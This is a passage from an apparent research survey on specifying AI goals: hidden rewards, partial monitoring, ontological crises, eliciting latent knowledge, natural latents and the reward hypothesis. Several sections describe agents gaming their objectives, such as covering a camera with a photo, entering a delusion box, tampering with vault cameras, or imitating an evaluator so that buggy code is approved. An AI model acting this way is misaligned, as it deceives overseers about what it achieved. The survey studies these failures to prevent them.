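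$$R(\mu)=\mathbb E_{h\sim\mu\pi}\,[r(h)].$$

Here $\mu$ is the instrumental state when the experiment starts, and $h\sim\mu\pi$ means that the agent experiences $h$ by following $\pi$ from $\mu$. The score is an *unbiased estimate* of the reward, so it is right on average, although a single score may be far off. Conversely, any experiment that is certain to finish, with any bounded scoring rule, defines a continuous affine reward function.

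Suppose the reward in the lamp example is $0.7x+0.3y$. The agent can press the first button with probability 0.7 and the second with probability 0.3, and score 1 if the lamp lights. The general proof uses the same trick. Kosoy splits the reward into parts that depend on longer and longer stretches of the future, and the agent picks one part at random to test.

The experiment estimates what the reward was when the experiment began, and it may destroy the thing it measures. Kosoy imagines Clippy, an agent that wants paperclips, standing outside a closed box. Clippy can pull levers to control manipulators that shape scrap metal inside, where mice run around and damage things. The sounds from the box give Clippy only hints about what is happening. It can open a shutter to see the metal, but this makes the manipulators move chaotically and ruin whatever it has made. Clippy therefore has to open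 the shutter occasionally to learn which levers work, but keep it closed most of the time so that there are paperclips inside.

An agent that valued only what it observed would serve an unobserved quantity badly. *AGI will have learnt utility functions* describes such a paperclip maximiser. It would spend all its time staring at its paperclips, because looking away to make more would count as losing them. Clippy's reward instead depends on what it *would* see if it looked.

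Designers still have to choose the right experiment. If the cleaning robot's reward depends on what it would see by looking through its camera, it can earn the full reward by covering the lens with a photograph of a clean room. An experiment that starts by removing anything in front of the lens would fix this, but it would not detect that someone had reprogrammed the camera.

### How much it costs to find out

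An agent may be unable to perceive its reward even when it sees everything around it. In another of Kosoy's examples, a robot has to sort balls by weight. Some are solid gold and some are solid silver, so their colour indicates which are heavier, but the robot doesn't know whether gold or silver weighs more. It has to weigh some balls to learn what the colours indicate about weight.

Kosoy proves a regret bound for agents of this kind. If $T=1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps the agent cares about, where $\gamma$ is its discount factor, then for large $T$ its regret per step is at most a constant times

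$$\sqrt[3]{(\tau+t)(D_1+1)(D_2+1)\,\frac{\ln T}{T}}.$$

The bound increases with the average length of the experiment ($t$), how much the agent loses by being in a bad state rather than a good one before it can recover ($\tau$), and the variety of the candidate reward functions ($D_1$ and $D_2$, two measures of their complexity). It applies only if $\tau$ is finite, which rules out irreversible mistakes, including the agent's own destruction. The complexity of the possible environments affects only a smaller term, but Kosoy warns that this term could be significant in practice.

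Ignoring the logarithm, the total regret grows as $T^{2/3}$, whereas in Kosoy's corresponding bound for visible rewards it grows as $T^{1/2}$. A rough calculation explains the higher rate. If an agent runs $n$ experiments that cost $c$ each, its estimates are off by about $1/\sqrt n$, which costs it about that much at every step. The total loss is

$$\frac{T}{\sqrt n}+cn,$$

which is lowest when $n=(T/2c)^{2/3}$ and is then proportional to $c^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With a million steps and a cost of 0.5, the agent should run about 10,000 experiments and will lose about 15,000, or 0.015 per step. An agent that sees its reward anyway doesn't have to pay for the information separately.

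The same rate appears in a simpler setting, where the agent can see the reward of its latest action by accepting a fixed penalty. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies when the agent should do this. If its set of options is fixed, it should observe its rewards for a while and then stop for good. An agent that skips an observation learns nothing, so at the next step it faces the same decision with less time left to use what it would learn.

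It is hard for an agent to decide when to stop asking to see rewards. Common exploration methods don't help, because they favour options that might turn out to be good, and asking to see a reward is always worse by exactly $c$ than taking the same option without asking. An agent that considers only the value of the next answer will usually stop too early, because one answer rarely changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues propose that the agent estimate how many answers it would need to change which option it prefers, and compare their total cost with the loss it expects if it commits now. In their tests, this rule never quite beat the alternatives but coped better with different costs. They also note that some rewards are never worth asking about. The opening position in chess occurs once in every game whatever the player does, so knowing its reward cannot improve any decision.

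The $T^{2/3}$ rate is a worst case. *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025) studies a learner that can pay to see the results of any of its options, including those it did not choose. Its algorithm's regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ when an adversary sets the losses, but only as $\log T$ when the environment is stable and one option is clearly best in each situation. Going from a million steps to a billion multiplies $T^{2/3}$ by 100 and $\log T$ by 1.5. In such a stable environment, an agent can therefore serve a quantity it rarely observes, if it can occasionally pay to observe it. The smaller the gap between the best option and the next, the more observations it has to pay for.

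### Which hidden losses can an agent learn to avoid?

*Partial monitoring* is a general theory of learning from incomplete feedback. In each round the learner chooses an action, the environment produces an outcome, and the learner sees only a symbol that depends on both. The learner knows the loss, or how bad the result would be, for each combination of action and outcome, but it never sees the outcome or the loss. The theory covers only problems with no lasting state, so it excludes experiments that take many steps, like Clippy's.

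The difficulty of such a problem depends on whether the learner can work out, from the symbols, how the losses of two actions differ. The actions that matter are *neighbours*, meaning pairs that are tied for best when the outcomes have certain probabilities. *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (2018) completed the proof that every problem with finitely many actions and outcomes belongs to one of four classes:

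| Class | Condition | Worst-case regret over $T$ rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | One action is best whatever the outcome | 0 |
| Easy | The learner can compare any two neighbours by using only those two | About $T^{1/2}$ |
| Hard | Comparing some neighbours requires a different action | About $T^{2/3}$ |
| Hopeless | The learner cannot compare some neighbours at all | Proportional to $T$ |

Kosoy's two-button problem belongs to the class called "hopeless", which *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023) illustrates with two actions that give the same feedback.

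*Efficient contextual partial monitoring with general function approximation* (Balagopalan, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes a spam filter that shows how a small change can move a problem from one class to another. The filter can put an email in the inbox or the spam folder, and a mistake incurs a loss of 1. It finds out whether an email is spam only by asking the user to classify it, which incurs a loss of $c$. If $c$ is less than one half, asking is already the best action for emails that are about equally likely to be spam or not, so the filter gets information without extra loss and the problem is easy. If $c$ is more than one half, guessing always has a lower expected loss than asking, so the filter must accept extra loss to get information and the problem is hard.

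Some learners use extra information about each case, such as the text of an email. Until recently, methods for these learners either achieved the best possible rates but required an intractable calculation in every round, or were fast but made strong assumptions about how the outcome depends on that information. Balagopalan and colleagues give the first fast methods that achieve the best rates without such assumptions. In one of their tests, a service can answer a question with a cheap language model or pay for a stronger one. If it uses the cheap answer, it never learns whether that answer was wrong. Their method was better than earlier ones at deciding when to pay. However, the test's loss table treats the strong model's answers as correct, so the service is really learning to avoid disagreeing with the strong model.

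### Rewards that are only sometimes visible

A *monitored Markov decision process* adds lasting states to this setting. A separate part, the monitor, determines whether the agent sees its reward at each step. The agent may be able to influence the monitor, for example by pressing a button or staying where there are sensors. The agent's task is to maximise total reward, including rewards it doesn't see. The monitor can hide a reward but never falsifies one, so the framework doesn't cover tampering.

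*Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) shows why optimistic exploration, a standard method, fails when an agent can't always see its rewards. In the paper's example, an agent can collect a small coin nearby or a large one further away, but it sees what coins are worth only after pressing a button, which lowers its reward. An optimistic agent assumes that both coins have the highest possible value until it learns otherwise, so it takes the nearer one every time and never finds out that it is worth less. To find the best policy, the agent has to press the button first, even though doing so looks wasteful.

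*Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2025) compares three ways for an agent to treat the missing rewards. A simulated robot gets 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. It sees these rewards only when it asks for monitoring, which subtracts 0.2 from its reward at each step. A robot that counted unseen rewards as zero kept asking for monitoring at every step, much like the agent that keeps looking at its paperclips. A robot that learned only from the rewards it saw asked for monitoring whenever it watered a plant. A third robot trained a model on the rewards it had seen to predict the rest. It soon stopped asking for monitoring but kept watering correctly, so it was serving a reward it no longer observed.

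This works because the robot could have seen any of the rewards by asking. If some rewards are never visible, the problem may be *unsolvable*, meaning that no single policy is best for every reward function that fits what the agent can see. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the agent assume the worst about such rewards. In the paper's example, going up leads to gold bars, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a treasure chest, but the agent can never see which. It tries going left several times, sees nothing, and settles for the gold.

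A pessimistic agent might avoid hidden rewards before finding out whether it could see them. Kazemipour and colleagues therefore set aside some episodes in which the agent tries only to reveal rewards it has not yet seen. They prove that the agent makes a limited number of poor choices before it acts almost as well as possible under the worst-case assumption. The limit is inversely proportional to the lowest nonzero chance of seeing a reward, so rewards that show up 5% of the time can take about 20 times as long to learn as rewards that always show up. Their method beat the best earlier one in 43 of 48 test problems and matched it in the other five.

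As with the rewritten reward, the guarantee compares the agent with a standard that may differ from the true reward. In the paper's experiments, the treasure is worth 1, the gold 0.1 and the snake −10. If the left path had these values and really led to the treasure, the agent would miss out on 0.9 every time while fully meeting the worst-case standard. With these values the caution is often justified, because going left is better on average only if the chance of treasure is above about 92%.

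An agent can also guess that the rewards it can't see resemble the ones it can. Mohammedalamen and Bowling put their robot in a room where it saw its rewards only in the left half. This problem is formally unsolvable, because nothing the robot observes rules out that watering plants is bad in the right half. The robot still watered plants almost equally well in both halves, because its reward model treated plants on the right like plants on the left. The designers knew this guess was correct, but the robot had no way to check it.

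They then added cacti to the right half, where watering one carries a penalty of 1. The robot never saw this penalty, and it watered the cacti about as often as the other plants, even though they looked different. To make the robot more careful, they trained 500 reward models and chose a policy that does well according to the most pessimistic models in random samples. In a further test, the ordinary robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant about four times per episode, roughly as often as familiar ones, although this varied widely between runs. The careful robots watered it about a fifth as often and still watered the familiar plants. The robots in this test had seen the penalty for watering cacti in the left half, which gave their reward models some basis for differing predictions about unfamiliar plants. In the earlier test, the robot had seen no kind of plant that it should always leave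 dry.

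## How can a goal pick out things in a model not yet learned?

The designers of the plant-watering robot could name everything its rewards concerned because they had built the room. When an agent learns its own world model, its designers have to write the goal before training determines which variables the model will contain.

Suppose designers want an agent to make as much diamond as possible. Chemists define diamond precisely, as carbon atoms in a lattice where each atom bonds to four others. If the agent's model had a variable for every atom and bond, the designers could write a utility function that counts carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. But the learned model might describe stones by their hardness and sparkle and have no variables for atoms, so the function would have nothing to count. Or the model might start with atoms and later replace them with a more accurate description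 of matter, and the function would stop working.

A model's *ontology* is the set of objects and variables it uses to describe the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) explains that an agent that replaces its ontology faces a crisis if its goal refers to things the new one lacks, and it can't plan until it has reinterpreted the goal. In de Blanc's example, an agent taught classical physics has to keep a region at a certain temperature, and it understands temperature as the movement of atoms. If it switches to a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it no longer knows what to maintain.

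Hibbard proposes that the agent match a designer's descriptions to its learned variables, which assumes that a match exists. Goals about future observations, such as Kosoy's rewards over instrumental states, don't need to be translated when the model changes, because the sensors stay the same. De Blanc prefers to define the goal over the world and translate it when the model changes.

### Translating a goal from an old model to a new one

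De Blanc considers models with a finite number of hidden states. Each model has a matrix $T^x$ for every action $x$, whose columns give the probabilities of the next state, and a matrix $A$, whose columns give the probabilities of each observation. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The procedure looks for a map $\varphi$ that turns each new state $s$ into a probability distribution over old states $s'$. The utility of a new state is then the expected utility of its translation:

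$$U_1(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_0(s').$$

To find $\varphi$, the procedure also looks for a map $\psi$ in the other direction. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other. The agent can translate a new state into the old model, predict there what an action will do, translate the result back, and get nearly what the new model predicts. The two models should also predict nearly the same observations. The procedure therefore minimises

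$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\psi T_0^x\varphi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\varphi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\varphi T_1^x\psi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\psi),$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between matching columns, added up over the columns.

In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. The best map found was roughly this:

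| Cell in the new model | Translation into the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The translated utility is 1 for the fifth cell and 0 for the rest, so the agent still goes to the right end.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to finite models with the same sensors and actions, and the calculation becomes intractable for large models. Even for the corridor, a simple search got stuck at several inferior maps, and the map in the table was the best of ten runs.

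A more basic limitation is that $\varphi$ depends only on the structure of the two models, not on why anyone valued a state. Suppose the original goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, which is both one step from the right end and two steps from the left. In the longer corridor, these descriptions pick out different cells, the fourth and the middle one. The translated utility is 1 for the fourth cell and about 0.5 for the middle one, so the agent goes to the fourth. This is right if the designers wanted it one step from the right end, but wrong if they wanted it two steps from the left.

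The procedure can also mistranslate a state in which the camera is deceived. Suppose the cleaning robot's first model has two states, a clean room that looks clean and a dirty room that looks dirty. A better model adds a third, a dirty room behind a photograph of a clean one. The formula penalises translations that change the predicted image. If the camera is perfect, translating the third state as "dirty" has an infinite penalty, because in the old model a dirty room never looks clean. The best map therefore translates it at least partly as "clean", so covering the lens has some value again.

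### Learning the goal from examples

Designers could instead show the agent examples of what they want, and let it work out which feature of its model the examples share. Taylor and colleagues (2016) study this approach for *environmental goals*, which concern the world and not the agent's sensory data. In their example, a system's goal is to put a sandwich in a room. People place various objects on a scale in front of a camera and label the readings that come from food. The system might then make an object that weighs the same as a sandwich and looks like one from where the camera and the people are. The labelled examples don't distinguish this object from food. Adding sensors makes this harder, but a capable enough system may fool them all at once.

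Taylor and colleagues suggest starting from a state $G$ in which there is certainly a sandwich. A person puts one in the room, and the designers record what state the system's model is in. The utility of any other state $s$ is then

$$U(s)=-\lVert f(s)-f(G)\rVert,$$

where $f$ summarises a state as a short list of numbers, so utility is higher the closer a state's summary is to that of $G$. The system learns an $f$ that helps it predict what it would observe after any future actions. A real sandwich and a printed picture of one may look the same now, but moving the camera would reveal the paper. The two states therefore lead to different predictions and should have different summaries.

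A delusion box defeats this method. If the system connects itself to a simulation that responds to every action as a real room with a sandwich would, all its future observations will match those from such a room, and $f$ may give both states the same summary.

Taylor and colleagues tentatively propose that $f$ should change only slowly. Just before the system enters the simulation, it could still turn back and see an empty table, so its summary is far from that of $G$. If the distance is 10 and one step can change the summary by at most 1, the system is still at least 9 away when the simulation starts. But this rule alone would let the summary reach that of $G$ over the next nine steps. A strict limit could also interfere with legitimate work, since putting down a real sandwich changes the room suddenly.

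Demski examines a similar design in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018), using a system that learns from examples to build bridges. If the system learns to classify images, it can meet its goal by playing a video of a bridge in front of its camera. Like Hibbard's agent, it can avoid this by classifying states of its world model instead. This design also offers a way to resolve an ontological crisis, because the system learns the classifier again from the same examples when its model changes.

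But the hypothesis "a situation that people recorded for this system's training and labelled as a bridge" always fits the examples at least as well as "a bridge" does. Suppose people label 1,000 examples and get 10 wrong. The intended hypothesis, "a bridge", has to treat the mistakes as noise, and encoding which labels are wrong takes about 81 bits. The first hypothesis predicts every label, so a learner that weights hypotheses by length will choose it unless it is more than about 81 bits longer than the intended one. If there are no mistakes, the two fit equally well and the learner will choose the shorter.

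More examples cannot rule out the rival, because the designers would need a training example that they label as a bridge but that nobody has labelled as a bridge, which is impossible.

Demski suggests asking people to judge the hypotheses directly, for instance by classifying imaginary bridges in worlds where nobody labels anything. The system would then have to describe its model's states in terms people understand, which is also a translation problem.

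### Values that refer to a person's model

Even if people understood the descriptions, they would judge them using their own models of the world, which may be wrong. Wentworth argues in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) that human values are functions of latent variables, such as trees and other people's happiness, which people infer from the light and sound that reach them. People care about the actual state of these things, not just their estimate of it. But the variables belong to people's models, and may match nothing in an AI's model or in the world. It is unclear, for example, what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts.

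Wentworth models a person as an agent with a world model $M$ and a utility function $u$ over its latent variables $Z$, who chooses the action $a$ with the highest value of

$$\mathbb E_M[u(Z)\mid a].$$

The *pointers problem* is to find which functions of which variables in another model, or in the world, correspond to $Z$, and to say what "correspond" means. An AI trying to help this person could calculate with $M$, but $M$ may predict badly or be unable to represent the AI's plans. For example, a premodern person's model may not include anything like genetic engineering. If the AI uses its own model instead, $Z$ may have no counterpart there, and then $u$ has no inputs.

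Asking people to rank outcomes doesn't avoid the problem. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds, including one with a genocide in a remote country. If no picture shows the genocide, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If the person gives low ranks only to worlds where mass graves are in the news, the AI may learn that people prefer massacres to go unreported.

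People's choices don't contain enough information either. Someone may value the happiness of strangers whom their decisions will never affect, and this won't show in their behaviour.

Some human concepts do seem to correspond to something in the world, such as Wentworth's example of "tree". The same pattern occurs all over the Earth, and examining one tree helps predict what others are like, so even an alien with a very different model would find the concept useful. The same is probably true of diamond.

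When a concept corresponds to nothing, a map between models can't settle what to do. Someone who stops believing in ghosts might stop caring about them, or might decide that what mattered was honouring the dead. People have a lot of experience revising their values this way, so an AI could try to learn how the person whose values it is learning would want such a case handled, as another fact about those values. The answer might differ from person to person.

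Language models can interpret the word "diamond" as people intend it in most conversations, so they probably have variables related to diamonds. But designers still have to attach the goal to the right one. A model that has learned from human writing probably represents both what is a diamond and what people would *call* a diamond, and the two differ when people are wrong.

### What a model knows and what a person would believe

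In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) study this difference with the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's many devices. The system's central part is a predictor, which takes in the camera's video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge how good some of the predicted videos look, and another program learns to imitate their judgements. The system then carries out the sequence of actions whose predicted video this program scores highest.

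Many plans are too complicated for people to follow. Such a plan might swap the diamond for a fake or make the camera show a false image, and the predicted video would still look perfect. But the predictor could hardly forecast what a tampered camera will show unless it somehow represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues therefore add a *reporter*, a program that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answers are honest, people can reject a bad plan without understanding it.

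The obvious way to train the reporter is to use situations where people are sure of the answers, and hope that its answers remain true in harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The *direct translator* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. Suppose the predictor records what is at every point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's bag" and "abroad". The direct translator finds the diamond's coordinates and looks up which of these places contains them. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the actions and the video, without using the predictor's information about the diamond.

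| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers clumsily with the camera | A suspicious image of the diamond | No | No |
| A thief takes it and tampers undetectably | The diamond | No | Yes |

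The training data contain only the first three kinds of case, because people can't label the last kind reliably. The two reporters give the same answers on all of these data, so they have the same error, and training on these data doesn't favour either. If some undetectable thefts get into the data, people label them "Yes", which raises the direct translator's error.

The outcome depends on which reporter training finds more easily. The direct translator could be simpler, because the predictor has already done most of the inference. But the translation gets longer as the predictor's ontology moves further from the human one, while simulating a person stays about as hard. Christiano and colleagues wrote the report at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *ARC's first technical report* describes learning this map between models as the core difficulty.

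Christiano and colleagues count a training method as a failure if they can describe one coherent case in which it would go wrong. Their argument therefore shows that the human simulator is possible, not that it is likely.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the argument as theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In one of their examples, an agent learns to say whether code is correct, and its answers are graded by an engineer who would miss some subtle bugs. Even if the training data contain no such bugs, so that every grade is right, an agent that predicts the engineer's verdict scores as well in training as an honest one. It later approves code that contains those bugs.

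They prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, any training method that depends only on the agent's performance in training may produce an agent that imitates the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training, and the agent can learn to predict them, every agent that performs optimally imitates the evaluator.

The theorems do not rule out methods that examine how an agent reaches its answers. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the ambiguity between honesty and imitation remains even when there is no ontology to translate.

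One proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations with identical videos, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator has to give the same answer to both, so training can reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter's answers could differ without being right, because it could tell the situations apart by some irrelevant detail or get them the wrong way round.

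*Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines the Center's later work, which tries to separate predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from those in which someone has tampered with the cameras. The method looks for predictions that the model reaches in an unusual way, which might not require a full translation of the model.

### When two models must share a variable

Direct translation is possible only if the human variable is a function of the AI's variables. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove when this must be so. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable has to account for everything that $X_1$ and $X_2$ have in common. Alice's latent variable $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it meets two conditions:

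- *Mediation*: once we know $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells us nothing more about $X_2$.
- *Redundancy*: $X_1$ alone is enough to determine $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

Suppose a gem breaks in two, and the pieces differ only in random scratches. The gem's material is then a natural latent, because testing either piece shows whether it is diamond or glass, and once we know that, examining one piece doesn't help us predict the scratches on the other. Wentworth and Lorell's own example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, which is the same in every region, while the regions otherwise vary independently.

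If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. Each piece of the gem reveals the material, so the pieces have it in common. Bob's latent accounts for everything the pieces have in common, so it must determine the material, even if Bob has never thought of "diamond" as a category.

Unless we assume more about Bob, Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of his only if hers is natural. Bob could use $X_1$ itself as his latent, since $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent given $X_1$. Alice's latent is then a function of his only if $X_1$ alone determines it. Bob could also use $X_2$, so $X_2$ alone must determine it too.

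If the conditions hold approximately, so does the result. If a test identifies the material correctly 90% of the time, and diamond and glass are equally likely, one test on a piece reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. Five independent tests reduce it to about 0.04 bits, which is close to redundancy.

Many things that people value seem more like a student's ability than like temperature. Ability may explain why two exam scores tend to agree, but neither score determines it. Two psychologists could therefore predict the same scores using latent variables that don't translate into each other. Happiness, which we infer from smiles and remarks, may be similar. More observations help only if they aren't all distorted in the same way.

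The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to agree in their predictions of $X_1$ and $X_2$, although they can disagree about everything else. It proves that a translation exists but doesn't provide a way to find it in a neural network.

### Do capable agents have world models at all?

If an agent had learned only which actions work, there might be no model to attach a goal to. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its choices reveal an accurate model of its environment. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent observes them all and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between them don't change.

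They recover the model by offering the agent choices between goals. Suppose pressing a switch lights a lamp with probability 0.35. The agent has to press it 20 times, and its first action commits it to one of two goals: the lamp lights at most $k$ times, or it lights more than $k$ times. The lamp has a 42% chance of lighting at most 6 times and a 60% chance of lighting at most 7 times. A perfect agent therefore chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 6 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 7. Someone who sees only these choices can infer that the lamp lights about a third of the time.

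An imperfect agent reveals its environment less precisely. Suppose that, for every goal with up to $n$ successive parts, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. Then the estimate $\hat P$ of any transition probability $P$ satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

With $P=0.5$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most 0.075 for goals with 101 parts and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001 parts. Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models in experiments with agents that were much less reliable than the theorem assumes. But the choices of an agent that is good only at achieving immediate results may reveal nothing about these probabilities.

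*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and don't see the full state, provided their success rate is more than half the best possible one. The result holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without ever finding out that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

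That dependence limits how much the theorems help a designer. Both assume that someone can already state goals in terms of the true states and that the agent responds to those goals correctly, which is what the designer of a diamond maximiser doesn't know how to arrange. The extracted model gives probabilities only for the states the questioner named, so we can't use it to discover a concept the questioner lacks or to identify the agent's counterpart of "diamond".

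In *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, Levine (2026) asks whose latent variables an extracted model uses, and whether an alien mind might divide the world into concepts that ours cannot express. Levine cites natural latents as a first answer, along with *condensation*, Sam Eisenstat's mathematical account of how an agent's concepts form. Levine adds that an earlier theorem of this kind, about causal models, does not show whether or how the agent represents the model internally.

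### Reading concepts out of trained networks

Learners often seem to arrive at similar concepts when they learn about the same world, which gives some reason for optimism. Wentworth and Lorell point out that today's neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people can interpret. Different networks also seem to converge on similar internal representations, and researchers have successfully merged separately trained networks. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must already have picked out most of the things a word might mean.

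The convergence doesn't show that the concepts are the same where it matters for a goal. The Othello networks that Vafa and colleagues tested predicted legal moves well, but often got the board wrong when further trained to output it. The evidence for convergence also comes from familiar kinds of data and fairly similar networks. A system whose science had moved far beyond ours might still share our concept of a tree but have little use for our concept of an atom.

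Current methods for reading and changing concepts inside networks are also limited. According to Levine, even the engineers who design an AI system can often follow its reasoning only by reading the text it produces along the way, and new models increasingly reason without producing such text. Levine also says that steering a model by changing its internal activity is often brittle and unreliable.

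Friedl and colleagues suggest giving feedback during training with methods that predict what a language model believes from its internal activity. Such a method could get around their theorem, because it doesn't judge the agent by its answers alone. But if researchers train the method on statements that people have labelled true or false, it faces the same ambiguity as the reporter in the vault. A network that has learned from human writing may represent both whether a statement is true and whether people believe it, and the labels agree with both wherever people are right. To tell which one the method has found, researchers need cases where the network represents the truth but the labellers got it wrong, and an independent way to establish the truth.

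## What should a utility function be defined on?

Even if researchers could reliably find the diamonds in a trained network's model of the world, they would still have to choose what their utility function takes as input. Designs so far have scored rewards, images, rooms and probabilities of future observations. This choice of input limits which goals a designer can state and determines what the agent must have beliefs about.

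| What the utility function scores | Goals it can express | What the agent's beliefs must cover |
|---|---|---|
| A sum of rewards, one per step | Goals in which the worth of a step doesn't depend on earlier steps | The next observations and rewards |
| The whole history | Any goal about what the agent does and observes | Complete histories, including how they might end |
| Hidden states of the agent's model | Goals about things the agent never observes | Those hidden things, even where no evidence can correct a mistake |
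| Facts about computations | Goals about anything a program could simulate | Physics and the outputs of programs together |

### Sums of rewards

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that the simplest option is enough. According to this *reward hypothesis*, we can think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" as maximising the expected sum of a reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out what a goal must be like for this to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, and start from four standard axioms of rational choice:

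- *Completeness*: the agent can compare any two options, even if it is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: its preferences never go round in a circle.
- *Independence*: if it prefers an apple to a banana, it also prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks a banana between an apple and chocolate, some lottery between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as the banana.

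Preferences that satisfy these axioms correspond to a utility function over histories. A designer can turn it into a reward in much the same way as before, by setting the reward at each step to the change in utility. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened so far, so calculating it requires perfect memory. Reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

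A Markov reward is enough only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Suppose the agent prefers one future to another, and we put the same step $t$ in front of both. The strength of its preference may then shrink by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which depends only on that step, but the preference can't reverse. Bowling and colleagues prove that the five axioms hold exactly when the utility function has the form

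$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history that begins with $t$ and continues with $h$, and the empty history has a utility of 0.

For example, suppose a plant needs water exactly once, and the robot's camera shows the same image whatever the robot does. Watering once has utility 1, and watering twice has utility 0 because it drowns the plant. The formula requires $r=1$ and $1+\gamma=0$, so γ must be −1, which the axiom rules out. If the robot could see whether the soil was wet, a reward of 1 for watering dry soil and −1 for watering wet soil would solve the problem.

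Abel, Dabney and colleagues prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that some tasks have no suitable Markov reward, even when the agent sees the full state of its environment. In one of their examples, with two states and two actions, the designer accepts any policy that takes a different action in each state. A reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal must make both actions optimal in both states. The policies that take the same action in both states are then optimal too, although the designer rejects them. Another such task is "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state records only the agent's position. This task would have a suitable Markov reward if the state also recorded the agent's first move.

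Abel and colleagues also sampled random sets of acceptable policies in small environments. In nearly every condition, some sets had no suitable reward, and this happened more often when the policies in a set differed more from one another. Their efficient algorithm finds a reward if one exists, so a designer can use it to check whether the state leaves out something the task depends on.

None of this makes a reward refer to the room instead of the image. Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to preferences over what the designer observes, and the designer may observe more than the agent does. The designer could then penalise the robot for a photograph that the designer notices on the lens, but not for dirt that neither of them ever sees.

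### Whole histories

A utility function over whole histories doesn't need the fifth axiom, so it can value watering a plant exactly once. In the 2012 essay *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch proposes replacing AIXI's rewards with such a function. The sum of rewards is a special case.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to a wide class of utility functions over finite and infinite histories. AIXI's predicted probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some of the programs it uses as hypotheses output a few observations and then nothing more. No algorithm can identify all of these programs, so AIXI can't leave them out, and Wyeth and Hutter have to interpret the missing probability.

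The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance of death, in which case designers must give a utility to every history that could end. It can also be interpreted as ignorance, meaning that something will happen next but the agent has no idea what. Under this second interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter consider every way of spreading the missing probability over the possible continuations and use the lowest expected utility, which is called a *Choquet integral*.

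They give an example with a safe action, which brings a reward of 1, and a risky one, which brings a reward of 2. Each time the agent takes the risky action, there is a 50% chance that the hypothesis stops before the reward arrives. The reward at step $t$ has a weight of $2^{-t}$. An agent that always plays safe gets 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which adds up to 1. If stopping means death, an agent that always takes the risk gets

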